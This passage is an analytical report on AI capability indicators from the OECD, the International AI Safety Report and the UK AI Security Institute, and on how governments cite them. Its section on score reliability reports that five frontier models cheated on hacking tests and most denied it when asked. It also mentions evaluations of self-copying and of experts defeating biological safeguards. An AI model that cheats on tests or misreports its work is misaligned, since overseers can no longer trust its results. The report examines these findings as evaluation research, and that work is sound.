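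The report also adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had not included in the beta release. Consciousness will be especially difficult to rate from what a system does. In its social interaction scale, the OECD already warns that people tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive when they are not. For metacognition, it finds it hard to tell genuine self-monitoring from simple rules of thumb that give the same result. A user may not care which of these explains a good answer when rating a skill such as language, but it is the main question for a consciousness scale.

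Some readers could easily miss that the tenth scale, consciousness, is only a draft. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform has a summary of the OECD report that lists consciousness with the other nine indicators and doesn't mention its draft status. The summary also says that AI lags in creativity, although creativity was among AI's highest-rated abilities in the beta version. The summary may be careless, or the technical report may assess AI's creativity less favourably.

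### Which plans did the OECD carry out?

The OECD published a timetable with the beta version. The table compares its main plans with what is publicly known about them.

| Plan | Date in the timetable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Update the ratings | Beginning of 2026 | No new ratings on the project's page by June 2026 |
| Survey a panel of experts every month | Recruit in 2025, start in 2026 | No public sign of a panel or survey results |
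| Analyse possible AI breakthroughs with expert groups | 2026 | No such analysis on the project's page by June 2026 |
| Hold a workshop on missing tests | 2026 | Unclear |
| Begin developing new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Link the scales to jobs | None given | Published in May 2026 |

The clearest evidence of a delay is the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which members of a European Commission forum were discussing in February 2026 and which still describes the indicators as a beta version. It asks for benchmarks and evaluations and lists keeping the ratings up to date as one of two priorities for the year. By June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed the technical report and the new measure of job exposure, but no revised ratings. The page's list of conference presentations ends in January 2024,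 so it gives little evidence about whether the workshop took place.

The expert panel, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, would have been especially useful. Its members were to answer questions about abilities that no public benchmark covers, and their monthly answers could have shown how far experts disagreed and when their views changed. Without the panel or an update, the November 2024 ratings remain the latest that the OECD is known to have published.

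### The measure of job exposure

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, uses the nine scales to estimate how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations. Its "AI Capability Gap index" compares AI's level in each ability with the level a job needs. A job with a small gap is more exposed to AI. The paper is meant to help assess AI's effects on work and education over the next five to ten years.

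The OECD had outlined the approach a year earlier. Experts on a sample of jobs would judge what level of ability each job requires on each scale. Statistical and AI methods would then extend these judgements to the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, a US database of jobs, and to a similar European database. As a first example, the OECD looked at how teachers adapt lessons to their students. It tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. On the November 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

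In the 2026 results, office and administrative support jobs have the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Production jobs come next, followed by food preparation and serving, then sales. The gaps are larger for work that relies on judgement, social interaction or physical activity in varied conditions. The OECD stresses that the measure does not predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

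If the measure uses the November 2024 ratings, their errors carry over into the gaps. They do not affect every job equally. A simplified index shows why:

gap = sum over all abilities of max(0, level the job needs − level of AI)

The table applies this formula to three jobs with invented requirements on three scales. The first set of gaps uses the published ratings, which are 3 for language, 2 for problem solving and 2 for manipulation. The second assumes that AI has since reached level 4 on problem solving.

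| Job | Language needed | Problem solving needed | Manipulation needed | Gap with the 2024 ratings | Gap with problem solving at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial analyst | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Plumber | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The analyst and the plumber appear equally exposed under the old ratings, but with the new rating the analyst appears clearly more exposed, while the clerk's result stays the same. If AI has improved more at reasoning than at physical work since 2024, outdated ratings will understate the exposure of professionals in particular. A government could then spend too little of its retraining money on them, even if the measure correctly identifies office clerks as highly exposed.

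Adding up the gaps also treats one level of manipulation as equal to one level of language, which the scales do not justify. Comparing each ability separately is therefore more reliable than using the total.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, suggest a way to keep such comparisons current. They argue that people are well placed to say what their own work requires but not what AI can do, and that their judgements of AI soon go out of date. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important various abilities are for their work. They also labelled benchmark questions with the abilities each one demands, and how much of each, and used the results to estimate the same abilities in six AI systems. These estimates show the level of demand at which a system starts to fail, which is more useful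 than the overall percentage of questions it answers correctly. When a new model comes out, the researchers can test it without surveying the employees again.

The employees rated how important each ability is, not the minimum level their work needs, so this method can rank AI systems for a job but can't show that any of them is good enough. The OECD's scales do set a required level. The OECD's measure also keeps job requirements separate from AI ratings, so nine new AI ratings would be enough to update the gap for every occupation.

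## The International AI Safety Report and the UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

Governments can also use two reports more recent than the OECD's ratings. The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's research, while the UK's AI Security Institute bases its Frontier AI Trends Report mainly on its own tests. The Institute therefore knows how its scores were produced, which the AI Index team often can't say of the scores it collects. But outsiders can't check much of the Institute's work.

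### Who writes the Safety Report?

After the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government provided operational support for the Safety Report and agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), the first version, came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which followed in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris.

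Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, who decide the content. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopt suggestions "where appropriate", so no government has a veto. The company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all develop the kind of model the report assesses.

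Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated panel members for the 2025 edition. The American nominee, Saif M. Khan, worked at the US Department of Commerce. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries and the same three organisations. The only country no longer listed is the United States, where most leading models come from, though many of the writers still work at American universities.

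The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would consider AI's broader effects. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has findings in seven areas, including the economy and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

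### How the writers record disagreement

In the first full edition, Bengio and the other contributors state that they still disagree on "several questions, minor and major". The capabilities chapters of both editions express this with phrases such as "most experts agree" and "experts disagree". The chapters cite papers for the competing views but usually don't give the number of experts who hold each one, so readers can't tell whether "most" means 55% or 95%.

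Both editions list things that most experts say AI cannot do. The 2025 list includes useful robotic work such as housework, consistently avoiding false statements, and completing long projects independently. The 2026 list keeps these with small changes and adds solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight or long chains of reasoning, and performing as well in languages with little presence online as in English. The models of 2025 had both of these weaknesses too, so the longer list doesn't mean that AI got worse. The entry on novel insight soon looked dated, because by October 2026 the State of AI Report was tracking open mathematical problems that AI had solved.

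The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". This range reflects a real division among experts and may persuade governments to prepare for more than one outcome, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The 2026 report uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gives a historical comparison for each. Stalled AI would resemble passenger aircraft, which reached about 500 knots by 1960 and then stopped getting faster, while accelerating AI would resemble DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. The scenarios are more concrete than the 2025 wording, but the report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities.

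The reports include some numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Because the forecast gave numbers and dates, readers can check it against Benjamin Todd's figure of 94% for September 2026. That figure may cover a different mix of problems, but the experts appear to have expected this progress several years too late.

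### What changed between the two editions

The table compares the capabilities chapters of the two full editions.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence included | Up to 5 December 2024 | Published before December 2025 |
| Benchmarks in the main chart of progress | Eight or more since 1998, from handwritten digits to GPQA | SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond |
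| GPQA Diamond | 70% in September 2024 | "Over 80%" |
| Main measure of software skill | Share of benchmark tasks solved | Length of task that AI can complete |
| Growth in computing power for training | About 4 times a year | About 5 times a year |
| Gain in efficiency of training methods | About 3 times a year | 2 to 6 times a year |

The 2025 International AI Safety Report relied heavily on exam-like tests. Bengio reports that the best GPQA Diamond score rose from 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing, to 70% in September 2024, about the level of experts with doctorates. Scores on the MATH benchmark rose from around 5% to 94.8% in three years. The report also tracked the cost of using AI. Generating a million words cost about $25 in 2022, and by 2023 a model of similar quality could do it for almost $1.

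The 2026 International AI Safety Report still uses exams, but its GPQA figure of "over 80%" is old for a report with evidence up to late 2025, since the AI Index had already given 87.7% for late 2024. It covers the "evaluation gap" in much more detail, using the term for the difference between how AI performs in tests and how useful it is in practice. In one study it cites, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%. In another, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

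The most important new measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's researchers assembled 170 software and research tasks and measured how long each takes human professionals. They then found the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The International AI Safety Report says this length doubles about every seven months. Unlike a score out of 100, the measure has no maximum, but testers need increasingly long tasks to keep using it.

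The report's projections from this trend are cautious. It puts the task length at an 80% success rate at about half an hour in 2025, and expects "several days" by 2030. Doubling every seven months for five years would multiply half an hour by 2^(60/7), or about 380, giving 190 hours, or 24 eight-hour working days. The report also says the trend might overstate progress, because the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real projects, and because many employers would want a success rate above 80%.

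The International AI Safety Report gives two figures for how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030. The summary of its chapter on future capabilities gives 125-fold, and the chapter's main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth each year comes to 5³ = 125-fold after three years and 5⁵ = 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures probably cover different periods. A policymaker who reads only the summary would see a figure 25 times smaller than the five-year one.

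The estimate for more efficient training methods has a similar problem. The 2026 report widened it because the data cannot rule out any rate between 2 and 6 times a year, which is a good way to show uncertainty. But the report then says that progress at the top of that range would let developers match a model's abilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. At 6 times a year, a 100-fold reduction would take less than three years, and the reduction after five years would be nearly 8,000-fold.

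### Updates between editions

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was already out of date when it was published. After it was written, OpenAI announced test results for o3, including a breakthrough on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, acknowledging that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result was out of reach. He asked readers to interpret the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the report was written. The writers left the main text unchanged and added footnotes pointing to the note.

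In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) introduced the first of its "Key Updates", short reports published between full editions because the field moves too quickly for "a single yearly publication". The update covers models that reason step by step and work independently for longer, and what these abilities mean for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI. Bengio presents it as a report on new developments, not as a correction of mistakes in the January text.

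This partly answers the criticism of annual reports, but a reader now has to combine several documents to learn the current state of AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their report is a snapshot and that nobody maintains a comprehensive, continuously updated account of what AI can do. The first edition listed the same gap a year earlier.

### Tests that the publisher runs itself

The AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report made a summary of those results public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report offers a "clear, authoritative picture" that cuts through hype, but the government's press release describes the evaluations as "controlled tests,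 not real-world use".

The Frontier AI Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AI Security Institute staff tested the models' skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and software. They also tested whether the models could copy themselves to other computers and how easily people could get around their safeguards, and studied how AI affects its users. Some tests are sets of questions that software marks. In others, an AI agent must get through a simulated computer network, or people with and without AI attempt the same laboratory work.

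| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks of at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of hacking task with 50% success | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified self-copying tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
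| Expert time needed to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

These changes are large, but the first line of the report's findings describes them poorly when it says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The eight-month figure is the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete half the time. A success rate could not keep doubling, since it can double only once from 50%.

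Readers can't confirm the eight-month doubling time without the data behind the chart. If the length had risen from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour in two and a half years, the doubling time would be almost 12 months. The text gives "less than" ten minutes and "over" an hour, so eight months is possible. The list of milestones defines an apprentice as having less than one year of experience, while the glossary gives one to three years.

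Comparisons with people are a strength of the report. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be 1.175, a success rate of 54%. If the published interval of 2.8 to 7.9 is a 95% interval, the corresponding range for that rate would be 41% to 66%.

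AI does even better at troubleshooting experiments. Experts scored 44%, and the best systems scored almost 90% higher than that, or about 84%. Language models mark these answers, and the Institute says that checking the quality of such automatic marking remains a significant part of its work. It also had people carry out some of the written laboratory plans.

The Institute also explains how it calculates uncertainty. Staff usually run each task ten times per model and work out a success rate for each task. The standard error is then

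standard error = (standard deviation of the task success rates) / √(number of tasks)

The self-copying result comes from 11 tasks. Running each task more often would make its success rate more precise, but only adding tasks can show whether the result holds more widely. If the 11 success rates had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of their average would be 12 points and the 95% margin of error about 24 points either way. The rise from under 5% to over 60% is much larger than that, but a 10-point difference between two models would mean little. The chemistry and biology sets each have at least 280 questions, so the same standard deviation would give a standard error of only about 2.4 points.

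Most charts show the best result so far, so their lines can only rise or stay level. The charts show how the frontier has moved, but not whether a typical new model was better than the one before it.

### What outsiders cannot check

The AI Security Institute doesn't name the models in its results and keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret. Outsiders therefore can't rerun those tests, compare the scores with a company's own, or tell which developers are improving.

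The result on safeguards is hard to interpret because the models are unnamed. The Institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's biological safeguards as those of an earlier model. The later model could come from the same company, which would suggest that the company had improved its defences, or from a rival that had always taken more care. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the Institute found that recent models differ widely in how well they resist attack. It defeated the safeguards of every system it tested.

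The Institute says it withholds test details to prevent misuse, which is a convincing reason for tasks that involve dangerous biology. It says it leaves out model names because it wants to show general trends, not compare companies. That explains the choice but doesn't show that readers are better off without the names. Two other reasons seem plausible, though the Institute doesn't give them. Naming a poorly protected model could help attackers, and companies might give the Institute less access to models before release if it published unflattering results.

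A later study shows that the AI Security Institute can name the models it tests in some cases. The study compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. Both are open-weight, so the Institute can test them without a company's cooperation. They lagged the closed models by four to seven months, but the study covered only hacking skills, so the gap in general ability may differ.

Secret tests also have an advantage over public benchmarks because their questions are much less likely to end up in training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers may have trained models on public benchmark questions, which raises scores without making the models more capable. An outside auditor with confidential access could check scores on the secret tests without making the questions public. Some of the Institute's work is already open to inspection, including a paper on its self-copying tests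 and the software framework it uses for hacking tasks.

### Are the scores too high or too low?

In July 2026, evidence emerged that cast doubt on tests of this kind. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. If a test counts cheating as success, its score overstates the model's skill. The finding came seven months after the Trends Report and does not show how many of the earlier successes, if any, involved cheating.

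The AI Security Institute had instead emphasised that its tests may underestimate what models can do. Its staff often cannot give a model extra training, and they do not always build software around it or let it use as much computing power as possible. When they spent two weeks improving the software around one model, its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate.

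The dates on the charts could also understate progress. The Institute plots each model at its first release date, but for some older models it tested a later and possibly better version. If the later versions were better, the early results would look too strong and the improvement since then too small.

Cheating raises the scores and weak set-ups lower them, but there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out. Publishing a sample of the models' attempts on low-risk tasks would let outsiders judge how often a recorded success was genuine.

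### Software tasks in both reports

Both reports cover software tasks, and their main results come from about the same time.

| Source | Date of result | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, first full edition | August 2024 | A high-quality subset of SWE-bench | 45% solved |
| Bengio and colleagues, using METR's data | 2025 | 170 software and research tasks | 80% success at 20 to 30 minutes, 50% at about 2.5 hours |
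| AI Security Institute | Mid-2025 | Its own software tasks of at least an hour | Over 40% success |

The second and third rows are not directly comparable, because the Institute's category includes tasks longer than an hour, which should lower its average. In METR's data, success falls as tasks get longer, so the best model should complete between 50% and 80% of one-hour tasks. The Institute's figure is a little over 40%. The Institute's list of milestones shortens "at least an hour" to "hour-long", so a reader who sees only that list could wrongly conclude that the Institute found models to be much weaker than METR did.

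They may also measure task length differently. The Institute asked experts to estimate how long a person would need for each task. People often underestimate how long work takes, and if these experts did, some of the "one-hour" tasks would actually take a person more than an hour.

The two reports agree more closely on the speed of progress, although the Institute's estimate is for hacking and METR's is mainly for software. The Institute's doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, and METR's of seven months multiplies it by 3.3. Over three years, the multiples are 23 and 35. The Institute calls eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so its data are compatible with METR's faster rate. The agreement is partly independent evidence because the Institute used its own tasks, but it applied METR's method to them, so any flaw in the method would affect both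 estimates.

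## What governments have taken from these reports

In January 2026, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers used a coding score from the AI Index to show how fast AI was improving. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), AI performance on SWE-bench "jumped from 4 percent to 72 percent" between 2023 and 2024. The White House repeated the sentence in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President.

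### A coding score in the White House

Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The advisers rounded both figures correctly, named the benchmark and kept the years. Although they wrote "performance" instead of "share of problems solved", their 72% does mean 72% of the problems. The "near 100%" in the 2026 edition, however, does not mean that AI systems solved nearly all of the problems.

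The advisers changed the meaning of the figures. Stanford HAI had described SWE-bench as one of several new benchmarks introduced in 2023 to test the limits of AI, but the advisers use it as an example of models reaching "near-perfect scores on older benchmarks". SWE-bench was about a year old when a model reached 72%, and that model still failed more than a quarter of the problems. The advisers also don't mention that the 72% was OpenAI's own result for o3.

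To compare countries, the advisers quote Microsoft instead of the AI Index. Microsoft estimates that seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of the seven, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States. Readers can infer from this that China is at most 11 months behind, but not its exact lag. A lag in months is easier to understand than the AI Index's percentage of an Arena rating. The advisers call the performance gap between countries "relatively small". Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) nevertheless presented the January paper as showing that the United States is sustaining its lead. The paper supports that claim mainly with figures on investment and computing power.

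Most of what the advisers took from the annual reports also concerns money and adoption:

| Subject | Figure in the April chapter | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 4% to 72% on SWE-bench | AI Index |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubles every seven months | METR |
| Performance gap between countries | 11 months from first to seventh | Microsoft |
| Global corporate investment in AI, 2024 | $252 billion | AI Index |
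| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion in the US, $9 billion in China | AI Index |
| Organisations using AI | 55% in 2023, 78% in 2024 | AI Index |
| Government spending announcements | Chart of ten governments | State of AI Report |

Witnesses in Congress have used the AI Index in the same way. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025) cited it to a House subcommittee as evidence that governments were spending billions on AI infrastructure, and that governments and businesses were relying on more autonomous models in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

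Officials can also introduce errors when they reuse financial figures. The April chapter gives US private investment in 2024 as $94 billion in one place and $109 billion in another. Both figures come from the company Quid's data, and the difference is probably due to an inflation adjustment, which the text doesn't mention. In January, the Council of Economic Advisers correctly titled the State of AI Report's chart "Notable Announcements of Direct AI Spending", with an axis in billions of dollars. In April, the White House changed the title to "Number of Notable Announcements" but left the axis in dollars, so the new title wrongly implies that the bars count announcements. The error did not come from the State of AI Report, since the government's first version had the correct unit.

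### The gap with China in Congress

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, published on 13 April, found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Three days later, a House committee held a hearing on China's efforts to obtain American AI technology. The finding was directly relevant, but *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* mentions none of the annual reports and says that American technologies "are simply better". Its statistics concern people and research budgets, such as the share of top AI researchers in America who come from China.

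Kyle Chan, one of the witnesses, told the committee that Chinese policymakers are developing everything from chips to applications and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). If so, comparing the two countries' best chatbots covers only a small part of what the committee wanted to know.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, made the connection that Carson had not. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* reports on the hearing and then on a Stanford study "concluding that China is rapidly closing the AI gap". The words it attributes to the study's researchers also appear in *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), an article on Stanford's website. Lynch writes, under the heading "The Lead Evaporates", that the top US model leads "by just 2.7%". The article doesn't mention that the figure comes from Arena votes,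 so readers can't tell from it what the 2.7% measures.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, treats the gap between US and Chinese models more carefully. It says the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025" but that the best closed US models remain slightly ahead by most measures. Its evidence includes scores from Artificial Analysis and a chart of Epoch AI's index, which it notes combines 39 benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (pieces of text) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The paper gives the dates and units, and labels many of the Chinese companies' benchmark results "self-reported". It also warns that policymakers lack good data on how AI is used in applications, which model rankings can't provide.

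Some members of Congress want the government to produce its own measurements. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026) describes a draft House spending bill that would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards AI that does research on its own and improves itself. The department would have to use "independent, publicly available benchmarks" and compare China's progress with that of US systems over the same period. The US Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Husted and Warner, would also require an official report. A proposed amendment, the US House of Representatives' *Report on Artificial Intelligence Power of China*, would require the Commerce Secretary to report within 180 days and then annually for three years, and to include an assessment of AI chips.

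The House committee's conditions on benchmarks are hard to meet. The AI Index relies mostly on public sources, but not all of them are independent. The UK institute's tests are independent of the companies, but it keeps part of them secret. A State Department report that followed the committee's wording strictly could therefore leave out some of the best evidence, including secret tests by the US government's own CAISI.

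### The European Commission and the OECD levels

The OECD says its technical report on the nine AI capability scales received EU funding. It also cites the EU AI Act's requirement for regular monitoring as one reason policymakers need such indicators.

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists the nine abilities and explains that level 5 means full human capacity. It doesn't mention that the indicators are a beta version or give the OECD's ratings, which placed AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine abilities in November 2024. Leaving out the ratings at least prevents outdated ones from spreading, but the platform could have printed them with their date.

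For the AI Act itself, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to develop other tests. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many different tasks competently, but it doesn't specify a test for either. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reduces 14 mental abilities to four groups, covering attention, comprehension, abstraction and reasoning. It proposes labelling how much of each ability a test question demands, estimating a model's level in each group, and combining the four results into one measure of generality.

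How regulators combine the results could decide which companies the law covers. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three groups and 0.3 in the fourth, and the threshold is 0.7. The table averages these scores in three ways that Burden and colleagues consider.

| Average | Calculation | Result | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Geometric | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4) | 0.68 | No |
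| Harmonic | 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) | 0.60 | No |

A single weakness lowers a geometric or harmonic average more than an arithmetic one. Burden and colleagues let others choose the average and threshold, and aim for a method that will stay relevant for about two years.

A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify the most capable models, which have additional duties under the Act. A model would qualify if

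w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ threshold

where each *s* is a benchmark score and each *w* its weight. The suggested benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval. HumanEval was already saturated by then. A saturated test can still separate strong models from weak ones at a fixed threshold. But if regulators later wanted to raise the threshold, HumanEval would give nearly the same score to every leading model, and the other tests would have to decide.

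These commissioned studies are the clearest case of officials saying that research on AI capabilities affected their decisions. According to AI Watch (2025), a European Commission website, the experts' work "informed" the Commission's guidelines on which general-purpose AI providers have duties under the Act. None of the five annual reports was designed to answer that legal question, but some of the same people were involved. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, co-wrote both the OECD's metacognition scale and the framework by Burden and colleagues.

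### The UK government's choice of evidence

The UK government publishes one of the five reports and supports another, but its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites none of them. The assessment instead cites research on capabilities directly, including METR's work on task length. It came out on 28 January, six weeks after the Frontier AI Trends Report and shortly before the second International AI Safety Report.

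They also compare AI with people. In GDPval, a test of over 1,300 tasks based on real professional work that took experts seven hours each on average, the best model's output was at least as good as an expert's in nearly half of cases. This is clearer than a percentage of an unnamed human baseline, because readers learn who the people were and how the comparison worked. The officials warn that the tasks were precisely specified and self-contained, while real work is often more ambiguous. They don't mention that OpenAI developed the test.

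The UK Government uses International Monetary Fund estimates of workers' exposure to AI in its assessment, and cautions that researchers have not extensively checked such measures against what happens to jobs. The OECD's measure of exposure came out four months too late to be included.

The UK's AI Security Institute may have more influence on later editions, because the government plans to track AI capabilities with its own indicators, "drawing on work by the AI Security Institute and others". The institute could then shape what officials read even if no one cites its annual report.

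### Briefings, summaries and people

Officials can learn of findings in the 2025 AI Index without opening the report, because Stanford HAI published a digest, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). The digest combines AI's jumps in performance with a warning about gaps in standardised evaluation. The European Commission's adult-learning platform hosts a copy of the full report.

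Stanford staff also present the findings in person, where qualifications are easily lost. Fortune (2025) reported that Russell Wald of Stanford HAI told a business conference in Singapore in July 2025 that there were "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". That is a reasonable description of the overview chart, which includes only benchmarks with a human score, but it is too broad as a statement about tasks in general. In the edition Wald was presenting, people were still far ahead of AI on BigCodeBench and, when they had 32 hours, on RE-Bench. The White House advisers were more careful, writing that AI was far better than humans at many exams but that agents struggled with longer tasks.

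Policymakers also learn about these reports through the press, which can change what a figure means. The 2025 AI Index put the US lead over China on MMLU at 17.5 percentage points in late 2023. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported that US models "performed better 17.5% of the time". Taken literally, this would mean US models did no better than Chinese ones in more than 80% of comparisons.

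Some people connected with the reports have dealt with governments directly. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a member of the AI Index's steering committee, testified at a congressional hearing in June 2025. MarketBeat reported his testimony alongside the AI Index's finding that Chinese models had reached near parity on several benchmarks. Ian Hogarth moved from the State of AI Report to a UK government taskforce.

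The International AI Safety Report has the most formal channel to governments, because their nominees review the draft and can object to its findings before publication. Summaries can exaggerate the governments' role. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the more than 100 experts as nominees of countries and international organisations, when only some of them were.

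### Being cited and changing a decision

The publishers offer little evidence of their reports' influence. On its web page for the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI calls the AI Index a "trusted resource" for governments but gives no example of a decision it changed. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the same edition, says that media outlets and think tanks have cited the AI Index for years but doesn't count the citations.

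Even a complete count of citations would not measure influence. The White House chapter uses the AI Index to argue for policies such as the AI Action Plan and the tax law of July 2025. Both were in place when the advisers published the chapter's first version in January 2026, so its SWE-bench figure can't have led to either policy. An earlier reading of the AI Index might have influenced these policies, but the advisers don't say so.

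Citation counts would also miss uncited influence, such as an official reading a summary and then asking for a new study. Better evidence would be a draft policy that officials changed after reading a report, or interviews in which they explained what they would otherwise have done. The AI Watch statement about the EU guidelines is stronger evidence than a citation, although the word "informed" doesn't show which provisions the experts changed.

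### Is a shared set of yearly numbers useful?

The argument for a common reference is that people who disagree about policy can at least start from the same evidence. For example, AEI in Washington and Fudan University in Shanghai both used the 2026 edition to discuss competition between their countries. Fudan gives more context for the 2.7% figure than Stanford's article does, naming the Arena and the two models. Fudan also suggests that China, the United States and Europe could cooperate on how to assess advanced models, because all three find this difficult.

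The same analysis, from Fudan University, warns of a "measurement crisis" and says that regulation based on benchmark performance has reached its limit, but a misleading number weakens its argument. It cites a rise in SWE-bench Verified scores to nearly 100% as evidence that the test can barely separate the leading models. The best model on the leaderboard solved 76.8% of the tasks, so the test still had room to measure progress, and the headline figure was not a good reason for a regulator to abandon it. The warning has other support. GPT-4o's accuracy on one test of factual statements fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the questions contained a user's false belief.

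Yearly numbers can also be out of date by the time they are used, especially when one annual report quotes another. OpenAI announced o3's SWE-bench score in December 2024. Stanford printed it in April 2025, the economic advisers repeated it in January 2026, and the White House printed it again in April 2026, when it was 16 months old. The delay did little harm because the best score on the leaderboard had risen by only about 5 points. If the advisers had chosen FrontierMath from the same Stanford edition, they would have printed a score of 2% that was badly out of date.

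The evidence for the chapter's main caveat was also out of date. The advisers wrote in April 2026 that the best current agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves, and cited a METR post from March 2025. At the seven-month doubling time quoted in the same paragraph, the tasks AI could complete would have become about 3.6 times as long in those 13 months (2^(13/7) ≈ 3.6). The caveat may still have been true, but the post was too old to support it. Officials can avoid this problem by using an annual report to find a good measure and then looking up the latest result at its source.
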